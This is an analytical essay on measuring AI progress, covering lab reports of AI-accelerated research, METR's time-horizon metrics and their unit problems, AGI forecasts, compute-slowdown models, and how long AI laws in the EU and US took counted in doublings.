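Figures for how much AI the companies use do not show how valuable its work is. In October, OpenAI's agents worked an average of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, an 11-fold increase. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reported three days of agent work for each day of human research in September. The median researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices. These figures count running time and computing costs, and agents may spend much of that time on work that nobody would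 have thought worth doing before.

In the same interviews, OpenAI researchers complained about agents' research judgment and about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce important insights for training the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. At Anthropic, METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw early signs that it soon might.

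### Google DeepMind's different result

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment.

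A month later, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, was a major factor in recent gains. The News International reported the interview in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Both accounts can be true. AI may have started to help more after the period the October report covered. Or AI may have supplied a growing share of the effort while the pace stayed the same, because further progress was becoming harder. The chip industry needed more and more researchers just to keep up with Moore's law, and a chip company that replaced some of them with AI would not have sped up. The October report is stronger evidence about the pace than a remark in an interview because it contains measurements.

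Real differences between the companies may also explain the results. An earlier guess in *My picture of the present in AI* was that Google DeepMind was getting a much smaller speed-up than its rivals because its models were worse at coding and at working as agents. If some companies had sped up and others had not, one would expect an estimate like METR's 1.4 for all developers.

### What the companies choose to publish

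Outsiders cannot check most of this evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it did this to avoid helping other developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of progress in methods, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models.

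METR could at least disclose that it had lost this evidence, and it listed what it could not describe. Readers still have to trust its judgment on how much of the speed-up came from AI, because the AECI shows how fast scores rose but not why. Midway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it splits its compute between safety and making models more capable. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions.

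Anthropic's reports show how much wording can matter. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company said AI had made research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and Anthropic acknowledged in it that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

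The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at two, which the company crosses when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the increase to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

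METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report's employee survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was too small, the questions were too coarse and poorly framed, and earlier research had shown that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

OpenAI had similar freedom when it announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern". Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) points out that the company set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and judged the result.

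Each company also measures something different. OpenAI reports how often agents finish a delegated task alone, Anthropic reports how much of its work Claude leads under supervision, and Google DeepMind reports how many code changes need a person. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research work, while about 12% of Google's code changes needed no human contribution, but Anthropic's figure might not be higher if both companies used the same definition. Researchers at these companies use different tools and decide for themselves what to delegate. Naam wants Anthropic and others to publish data as detailed as OpenAI's, which would let outsiders compare success on tasks of the same length and follow the same measure over time.

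## What a comparison of doubling times can and cannot show

Most of the hardware records in Section 2 have doubling times of one to two years, while METR's time horizons have recently doubled every four months or less. These doublings measure different things, and the ratio between them depends on the units in which each is measured, so dividing 24 months by four does not show that AI improves six times faster than chips. Doubling times are more useful for estimating when AI will reach a particular level, although these estimates assume that the trend continues.

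### How the unit changes the doubling time

Engineers can describe progress in chips by the number of transistors per square millimetre or by the width of one transistor. Density is proportional to 1/width², so when density doubles, the width shrinks only to about 0.7 times what it was. If density doubles every 24 months, the width of the transistors on those same chips takes 48 months to halve.

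In general, if y is proportional to x^k, their doubling times are related by

T(y) = T(x) / k

A time horizon that doubles every four months doubles six times as often as transistor density and 12 times as often as transistor width halves. But it doubles only about three times as often as computing per dollar, which doubled every 13 months after 1980 in Nordhaus's data.

On some scales AI progress has no constant doubling time at all. Taking logarithms of METR's formula for the 50% horizon gives

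log₂ t₅₀ = α/β

where α is the model's ability score and β is how steeply its odds of success fall as tasks get longer. If β stays the same, each doubling of the horizon adds β to the score. GPT-5 had an α of about 4.0 and a β of about 0.57, so the scores after successive doublings would be 4.6, 5.1 and 5.7. The horizon grows exponentially while the score rises in a straight line.

Saying that the score has doubled also doesn't mean much. Going from 4 to 8 would take seven doublings of the horizon, and going from 8 to 16 would take another 14. The starting value of 4.0 also depends on METR measuring tasks in minutes. If METR used hours, GPT-5's score would be about 0.6, and it would double after roughly one doubling of the horizon.

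### Whether capability has equal steps

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps. The Celsius scale has equal steps because each extra degree is the same amount of warming. Without them, nobody can say that progress is accelerating or that one new model was a bigger advance than another.

Lewis distinguishes a test score from what people want to learn from it. The score indicates how well someone answers questions of that kind, which in turn indicates how good they are at the subject. Sprint times are a close measure of sprinting ability, so a person who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional. Mathematics scores are a rougher measure of mathematical ability. A student who scores six out of ten is probably better than one who scores four, but not 50% better. With rough measures like this, the scores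 usually rank people correctly but don't show how much better one person is than another.

Capability indexes have equal steps only because their designers assume a particular curve relating capability to test scores. Lewis notes that in Epoch AI's own comparison, a different curve, a straight line cut off at the top and bottom, fitted the scores equally well. Changing the curve would mostly affect small gaps between models, not the broad upward trend, but estimates of speed-ups are more sensitive to such assumptions. For example, METR got its range of 1.1 to 2.9 for the speed-up at Anthropic by changing its assumptions about task difficulty, according to the Chinese news report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026).

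Time horizons may also have this problem, even though an hour is a real unit. Lewis argues that the time people need for a task may rise exponentially with its difficulty. Someone who knows the multiplication tables can answer a question from them in a second, but might need weeks with a textbook to answer one from a doctoral exam. A doctoral student could answer the exam question far sooner, but few people would say the student was thousands of times better at mathematics. Psychologists often model response times this way, with differences in ability multiplying the time a task takes. If that is right, an exponential rise in time horizons could reflect steady growth in ability.

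Lewis also applies the hour scale to two consecutive Claude models. METR estimated the 50% horizon at 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. If every extra minute were an equal step in capability, Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. Measurement error explains part of this jump, and the 80% horizon grew by only 40%. But any exponential trend adds more than its entire previous total each time it more than doubles.

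*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an essay on LessWrong, makes a similar criticism of most benchmarks but objects less to time horizons, because they estimate something in the real world. This is a good reply if the question is practical, since employers pay for labour by the hour and a manager deciding what to delegate needs to know how long a job an AI can handle.

Lewis accepts that an AI that can do tasks twice as long might reasonably be considered twice as productive, but finds that the two are only loosely related in practice. While time horizons rose from about one hour to five, METR's estimate of AI's effect on software developers went from a slowdown of about 20% to a speedup of about 20%, with many caveats. The time a task takes humans is therefore a useful measure of which tasks AI can do, but a poor measure of how much its capability or economic value has grown.

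### Whether the acceleration in 2024 was real

Lewis also suggests that the speed-up that Epoch AI's index and METR's horizons both showed in 2024 may have come from a change in the tests. About a quarter of METR's tasks are very short, and the longer ones probably separate strong models from weak ones more sharply. As models moved on to longer tasks, the same progress in ability would have produced a steeper line. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards also separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and many test the mathematics, coding and reasoning that newer models are trained for.

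Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, because the same pattern could appear if the models' progress really had sped up. A single change in task type would also not explain why ryan_greenblatt's estimate of the doubling time fell again, from 185 days in 2024 to 135 in 2025, though both figures are based on few models. If the task type changed in the same way and at about the same time in both the index and the horizons, their agreement is weak evidence of acceleration.

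### Which comparisons survive

The date on which a technology reaches a given level does not depend on the unit used to measure it. If transistor density doubles every 24 months, it quadruples in 48 months, and transistor width halves over the same period. Similarly, the date on which AI first completes half of all year-long tasks is the same whether researchers plot hours, logarithms of hours or ability scores.

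Comparing one quantity's doubling times in different periods can also be meaningful. If METR's old and new tasks are comparable, we can say that the time horizon, measured in hours, used to double every seven months and now doubles every 3.6 months. This does not establish that ability itself is growing faster, because that would require a scale on which equal steps represent equal increases in ability.

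Transistors per chip and hours of human work have no common unit, so comparing their doubling times cannot show that AI improves six times faster than chips. Both could be expressed in money, and Lewis considers economic measures the least bad summary of AI progress. But that would compare the value of better chips with the value of better AI, and neither Moore's law nor METR's chart measures value.

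### From a doubling time to a date

Rearranging the growth formula from Section 1 gives the time needed to get from a starting level to a target:

t = T · log₂(target / start)

METR's November 2026 update put GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon at about 40 hours, or one working week. A working year of 2,000 hours is 50 times as long, so the horizon would have to double about 5.6 times (log₂ 50) to reach that length. The table shows how long this would take at three doubling times, and how much two possible errors in the starting level would add.

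| Doubling time | From 40 to 2,000 hours | Extra time if the 40 hours is 2.3 times too high | Extra time if horizons on real work are 33 times shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 20 months | 4 months | 18 months |
| 7 months | 40 months | 8 months | 35 months |
| 12 months | 68 months | 14 months | 61 months |

Counting from November 2026, the horizon would reach a working year in mid-2028, early 2030 or mid-2032. ErnestScribbler obtained the 2.3-fold error by assuming that all of METR's human times were wrong in the same direction. That error amounts to 1.2 doublings, which moves the date by only four months at the fast rate.

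An error in the doubling time, by contrast, matters more the further away the target is. If the doubling time is seven months instead of 3.6, AI reaches a horizon of one working month (about 167 hours) seven months later and a horizon of one working year 19 months later.

**The target**

The choice of target can matter as much as the doubling time. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, has used time horizons to forecast an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, cut the 80% horizon needed for this from three years to one. That removes 1.6 doublings, or six to seven months at the update's doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months.

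Lewis notes that the required horizon has ranged from about 3 to 125 years across the project's forecasts, a difference of 5.4 doublings. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear which horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They have since added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up software engineers.

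A working year may also be the wrong kind of target. Cotra points out that very few tasks are a single year-long piece of work. Debugging one failing test is hard to divide among several people, but a month-long software project is fairly easy to divide, and people may even work better that way. If AI agents could split every large project into 80-hour pieces, they would only need an 80-hour horizon, which is one doubling from 40 hours, to complete a project of any size.

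Cotra doubts that splitting up a project will fully work, because the people on it benefit from understanding all of it. Splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. A two-month horizon, about 333 hours, is three doublings away, or 11 months at the fast rate. Because of this problem, one of Cotra's colleagues at METR has proposed measuring difficulty by how long a task would take a large team, rather than one person.

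**Real work**

The table's last column uses the 33-fold gap, or five doublings, that Naam found between benchmark-based horizons and OpenAI's internal results. The calculation assumes that horizons on tests and on real work grow at the same rate. Naam measured the gap at 80% success, so applying it to the 50% horizon gives only a rough guide.

The delay is much longer if AI improves more slowly on real work than on METR's tests. A horizon 33 times shorter than 40 hours is about 1.2 hours, and it would need 10.7 doublings to reach a working year. That would take 39 months if each doubling took 3.6 months, but 75 months if each took seven. If the horizon on METR's tests kept doubling every 3.6 months, AI would reach a working year on real work a year and a half after it did on the tests at the faster rate, and four and a half years after at the slower one.

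OpenAI's 50% horizon, as estimated in Section 5, gives a middle figure. It was 2 hours 13 minutes in October 2026 and had doubled in about five months. At that rate it would reach a working year after 49 months, in late 2030. This is more than two years later than the date implied by METR's number and recent doubling time, even though both trends are exponential.

None of these dates is a forecast of when AI will change the economy. *The Customer Is the Builder* calls its projections of the time horizon an extrapolation, not a forecast of when companies will stop buying software. Its evidence on the market is mixed so far. In a 2026 survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because coding agents could build what it needed, but purchased software's share of US investment still rose.

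### Why early data cannot show how a trend will end

Every exponential trend in a finite world eventually slows. Clock speeds rose steeply for decades and then nearly stopped in the mid-2000s. A reader commenting on Lewis's essay noted that Anthropic's revenue, if it kept growing at its recent rate, would equal the rest of the world's economic output in about three years. It is hard to tell from the early part of a trend when it will slow.

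Growth that slows as it approaches a ceiling follows an S-curve. In the simplest version, the growth rate is

r · (1 − x/K)

where r is the initial growth rate, x the current level and K the ceiling. At 1% of the ceiling, growth is only 1% slower than it was at the start. Suppose the time horizon has a ceiling of 400 hours and has now reached 40. If it began by doubling every 3.6 months, its current doubling time would be 4.0 months, a difference well within the error of METR's estimates. But about 11 months later it would reach 200 hours and be growing half as fast as at the start, and it would never reach a working year.

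Growth can also be faster than exponential. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before. The second and third would take 3.2 and 2.9 months, again too small a difference to detect. The horizon would reach a working year after 16 months instead of 20. But the total time for all further doublings, however many there are, is

3.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 36 months

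On this curve, the horizon would become infinite after three years. With a constant doubling time, it would by then be about 41,000 hours, or 20 working years. Under the third assumption, it would never exceed ten weeks. All three assumptions could fit today's data, just as Moss's four trend shapes all fitted METR's January 2026 results.

Researchers therefore have to choose the shape of the trend curve partly for theoretical reasons. The AI Futures Project has argued that if some future AI will outperform humans on tasks of every length, its time horizon will be infinite, so the trend must reach infinity at a finite date. A physicist among its readers objected that such curves are "unphysical" and that an exponential is usually the right default.

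The objection is weaker for time horizons than for physical quantities, because an infinite horizon does not require infinite ability. In METR's formula, the horizon also grows without limit as β falls to zero. A β of zero means that the model fails no more often on long tasks than on short ones, which could happen if agents learned to split any long task into short ones. This argument does not show when that would happen, so someone can accept that the horizon will eventually become infinite and still expect it to grow exponentially, or more slowly, for many years first.

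### What a slowdown in compute would do

Section 3 gave reasons to expect growth in training compute to slow. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled how this would affect time horizons. They assume that the horizon H depends on training compute C multiplied by the efficiency A of training methods. If C and H have both grown at constant rates, the relationship must be a power law:

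H = (constant) · (A · C)^γ

Methods improve through experiments, which need compute E, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find. The growth rate of A is therefore

(constant) · E^λ / A^b

where λ is how much extra experiments help and b how quickly ideas get harder to find. For A to grow steadily, this expression must stay constant, so A has to grow λ/b times as fast as E. If training and experiments each take a fixed share of total compute, and that total grows at rate g, then

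growth rate of H = γ · (1 + λ/b) · g

Only g varies on the right-hand side. If compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast, so its doubling time is twice as long.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family use nearly the same methods but different amounts of compute, so comparing them isolates its effect. On a logarithmic plot, the horizons rose with compute in roughly straight lines of similar slope, which accounted for 91% of the variation within each family and benchmark. The lines flattened somewhat for the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues do not regard two families as decisive evidence.

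In OpenAI's projection of its own spending, growth in compute slows from about 2028. Under that projection, the model puts a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the one-month horizon arrives seven years later than the old trend implied. The delay is longer at 80% because that horizon is shorter today, so more of its growth has to happen after the slowdown.

The model also gives large delays in the working-year example. Suppose the horizon doubles every 3.6 months for one more year, and then the growth rate of compute halves. The horizon would reach a working year after 29 months instead of 20. If budgets stopped growing after that year and compute rose only with price-performance, compute would grow at about a quarter of its earlier rate. The horizon would then double every 14 months and reach a working year after about 45 months in total.

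Recent progress does not fit the model well. Even without a slowdown, the model puts a one-month horizon in 2029, which now looks late. A working month is only 2.1 doublings from 40 hours, so horizons would reach it in mid-2027 if they doubled every 3.6 months, or in early 2028 if they doubled every seven. The model also implies that horizons grow faster only when compute grows faster, but their doubling time fell from seven months to less than four while training compute kept growing about fivefold a year or less.

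One possible explanation is that developers moved compute into reinforcement learning, which had been a small part of training. Compute for reinforcement learning could grow much faster than total compute, but only until it made up a large share of the total. If so, growth in horizons could slow even if growth in total compute did not.

The model also, by design, leaves out any speed-up that AI systems doing research could bring without more compute. If METR is right that AI caused most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic, this is a serious omission, because research done by AI might partly make up for slower growth in compute. The forecast is therefore best read as the likely effect of a slowdown if compute remains the main constraint.

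### How past forecasts have done

**Legg's forecast from 2009**

In December 2009, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, published one of the best-known early forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*. Legg plotted 50 years of supercomputer speeds and expected the fastest machine to reach 10¹⁸ operations per second by 2020. Legg thought roughly human-level AGI was most likely to arrive in 2025. The average of Legg's probability distribution was 2028, and the 90% range was 2018 to 2036.

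The hardware forecast was close. Japan's Fugaku, the fastest supercomputer of 2020, reached about 4.4 × 10¹⁷ on the standard test, 1.2 doublings short of the forecast 10¹⁸ after a decade. A supercomputer first passed 10¹⁸ on that test in 2022.

Legg's AGI forecast is harder to grade. *Compounding Intelligence* (Qureshi, 2024) describes it as combining Moore's law with the insight that intelligence depends on compute. But Legg wrote that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. The date therefore also depended on his judgment about neuroscience and machine learning, neither of which had a doubling time. Carl Shulman, commenting on the post, asked how Legg could be 90% confident in that range when other well-informed people disagreed.

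Whether the forecast is right will also depend on how AGI is defined. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, Legg now distinguishes "minimal" AGI, which can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, from full AGI, which would also match exceptional human achievements. He expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

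**Cotra's forecast from January 2026**

Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026 is easier to check because it predicted a measured quantity. The long-run trend implied a 50% horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours. Cotra forecast 24 hours to allow for a recent speed-up, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. By early March, after the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, Cotra thought this forecast much too low and guessed more than 100 hours. Opus 4.6 had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 tasks in METR's suite that would take people more than eight hours.

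GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour horizon, measured on METR's enlarged suite, is at the 80th percentile of the January forecast but well below the March guess. Newer models may have longer horizons, and the two suites are not identical, so this result is not final. But the January forecast now seems less wrong than it did in March. The difference between 24 and 40 hours is 0.7 doublings, or less than three months at the recent pace.

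**AI 2027 and its revisions**

*AI 2027*, published in 2025, described AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Its co-author Eli Lifland said in an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measured progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. A preliminary update based on data to July raised this to 75%. At 65% of the predicted pace, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

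The AI Futures Project has since moved its forecasts both earlier and later. The table includes two of its milestones, the Automated Coder and the more advanced Superhuman AI Researcher. The second is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.

| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Automated coding to superintelligence | During 2027 (*AI 2027* scenario) |
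| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% chance before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 (all the authors) |

The latest change came from Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. They calculated that if METR is right, AI is already speeding up research as much as *AI 2027* had predicted for five months later. Their forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

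The new date relies heavily on METR's guess about AI's share of the speed-up, which implies that AI alone contributes a factor of about 1.7. Given METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall speed-up, that factor could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.6. A single uncertain estimate therefore moved the forecast substantially earlier in less than three months, even though the measured trends were running behind the scenario in July.

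**How to use the forecasts**

These cases are too few to establish how accurate such forecasts usually are. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, found that the field has too few resolved forecasts to check its calibration, meaning whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Forecasts also depend heavily on how the milestone is defined. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

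Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments use forecasts to plan for several scenarios and agree in advance on observable events that would make them revise their assumptions. Examples include AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own and AI largely automating more than half of AI research. Two-week tasks are one doubling beyond METR's latest 50% horizon. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August, though under human supervision.

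## How long lawmaking takes, counted in doublings

The European Union's (EU) AI Act took 39 months from proposal to entry into force. In that time, a quantity that follows Moore's law triples, while one that doubles every seven months grows 49-fold. California and New York each passed a narrower law in about nine months, and in June 2026 the US government, without passing any law, made an AI company withdraw its best models. The EU also needs technical standards so that companies can comply with its Act, and writing them has taken longer than the legislation did.

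### From proposal to law in the EU

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, then each settled their own position before negotiating a common text. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, they reached a deal on 9 December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, 39.3 months after the proposal. In doublings, that is:

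39.3 / 24 = 1.6 doublings, or growth by a factor of about 3

39.3 / 7 = 5.6 doublings, or growth by a factor of about 49

Most of the Act's duties start later than the Act itself, so the full count is higher.

| Stage of the EU AI Act | Date | Months since proposal | Doublings at 24 months | Doublings at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council adopts its position | December 2022 | 20 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
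| Parliament adopts its position | June 2023 | 26 | 1.1 | 3.7 |
| Deal between Council and Parliament | December 2023 | 32 | 1.3 | 4.5 |
| Entry into force | August 2024 | 39 | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| Duties for general-purpose models start | August 2025 | 51 | 2.1 | 7.3 |
| Commission can enforce those duties | August 2026 | 63 | 2.6 | 9.1 |
| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems start | December 2027 | 79 | 3.3 | 11.3 |
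| Rules for high-risk AI in products start | August 2028 | 87 | 3.6 | 12.5 |

AI changed enough during the negotiations to alter the law. The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by the risk of what they were used for, such as screening job applicants. That works poorly for a general-purpose model, which has no single use. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) reports that ChatGPT's release in November 2022 caught European policymakers off guard and led to significant changes in the Act.

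ChatGPT was only one of the causes. The Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022), published within a week of ChatGPT's release, already included provisions on general-purpose AI, which the Council must have drafted before the release. These provisions would have applied some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems but left the details to a later act. Parliament added transparency and safety rules for foundation models, the large models on which developers build other products, according to Mondaq's *European Parliament Adopts Negotiating Mandate on European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act*. The final text has a separate chapter for general-purpose models.

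The 49-fold figure therefore overstates how dated the Act was when it entered into force, because legislators can revise a bill while they debate it. The chapter on general-purpose models was only about eight months old at that point, or 1.1 doublings at the seven-month pace. By the time the Commission could enforce the chapter, it was 32 months old, or 4.5 doublings.

Many rules also don't refer to any quantity that doubles. Since August 2026, the EU has required chatbots to tell users that they are talking to an AI (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). That requirement makes as much sense for a model with a 40-hour time horizon as for one with a four-minute horizon.

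### Why the EU postponed some of its rules

The rules for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or credit decisions, were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), dated 19 November 2025, proposed amending the Act. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original start date, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It delayed the rules by 16 months for stand-alone high-risk systems and by 12 months for AI built into regulated products.

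The amending law, European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives as its reasons that the technical standards were late and so were the national authorities meant to supervise the rules. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for the standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard came out in October 2026, 41 months after the request. The Commission has not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models, and points companies to a voluntary code of practice instead.

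The amendment took only eight months, about a fifth as long as the original Act. During those months, Parliament and the Council also added a ban on AI systems that make images of child abuse or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban applied from 2 December 2026, little more than a year after the Commission's proposal. EU institutions can act faster on a narrow question or against a fixed deadline than they did on a law covering most uses of AI.

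The EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply on schedule in August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to fine companies that break them. According to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026), this made Brussels the world's top AI regulator. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025) reports that models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Those two years are 3.4 doublings at the seven-month pace, so companies may withdraw many of these models before the deadline.

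### State laws in California and New York

In February 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, less than eight months later. One of his objections was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

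Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025, under nine months after its introduction, and took effect on 1 January 2026. It is milder than SB 1047, since large developers have to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents but do not have to hire auditors. SB 53 took effect 23 months after SB 1047 was introduced, or 3.3 doublings at the seven-month pace.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months after its introduction. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only in December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. The act's duties start on 1 January 2027, 22 months after it was introduced.

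### Acting without a new law

A president can act faster still. On 30 October 2023, Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the largest models to report to the government. That was 11 months after ChatGPT's release and nine months before the EU's AI Act entered into force. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, so it lasted less than 15 months.

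In June 2026 Trump signed his own order, which called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. Then, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them 19 days later, on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

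The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, also set short deadlines. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. The first deadline falls three months after the signing, less than one doubling even at the recent pace of one every 3.6 months. Newsom vetoed a similar audit requirement two years earlier, but the Accord's commitments are voluntary.

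The table puts these laws and actions on one scale. For the executive actions, it gives how long they lasted or how much time they allow, in months, because the public record does not show how long officials spent preparing them.

| Law or action | Period counted | Months | Doublings at 24 months | Doublings at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Proposal to entry into force | 39 | 1.6 | 5.6 |
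| EU amendment of 2026 | Proposal to entry into force | 8 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| California SB 1047 | Introduction to veto | 8 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| California SB 53 | Introduction to taking effect | 12 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| New York RAISE Act | Introduction to start of duties | 22 | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| Executive Order 14110 | Signing to revocation | 15 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| June 2026 executive order | Longest access before a release | 1 | 0.04 | 0.1 |
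| Export-control action | Withdrawal to restoration | 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
| White House Accord | Signing to first deadline | 3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The Commerce Department could use export controls at once, but Congress designed them to restrict what leaves the country, not to approve AI models. No statute set out when a model is too dangerous to release or how a company could show that it is safe.

The fast route was also less open. In early November, the US administration was still refusing to release information about the June framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). The EU, by contrast, published its drafts, and Parliament recorded 499 votes for its position, 28 against and 93 abstentions.

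Executive action is also easier to undo. The Trump administration revoked Biden's order and announced in May 2025 that it would scrap the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export rules that the Biden administration had issued only four months before. Caputo (2025) notes in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that many rules made under Biden's order still stayed in place until the agencies responsible could rescind them. Statutes can change too, as the EU's postponement shows, but that change took a public proposal and the agreement of both Parliament and the Council.

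### How compute thresholds work

Some AI laws do set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a model's developer has legal duties. As training compute doubles, it can overtake this threshold. Legislators chose to measure compute because a developer can calculate it before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model's capabilities until the model exists. Caputo adds that large training runs need scarce chips and energy, which regulators can track, and that only a few wealthy companies can afford such runs.

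Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model above the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk" (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). Its developer has to notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the same category if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

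Biden's order, SB 53 and the RAISE Act all set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Biden's order had a second threshold for computing clusters able to perform 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days. At a third of full speed, the rate OpenAI assumed in its estimates of past training runs, it would take about five weeks.

### How fast the thresholds age

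A tenfold increase is log₂ 10, or 3.32, doublings. If training compute doubles every 5.3 months, as O'Neill and colleagues estimated, the time needed is

5.3 × 3.32 = 17.6 months

The tenfold difference between the EU and US thresholds amounts to about a year and a half of growth in training compute. At the pace of Moore's law, the same growth would take more than six and a half years.

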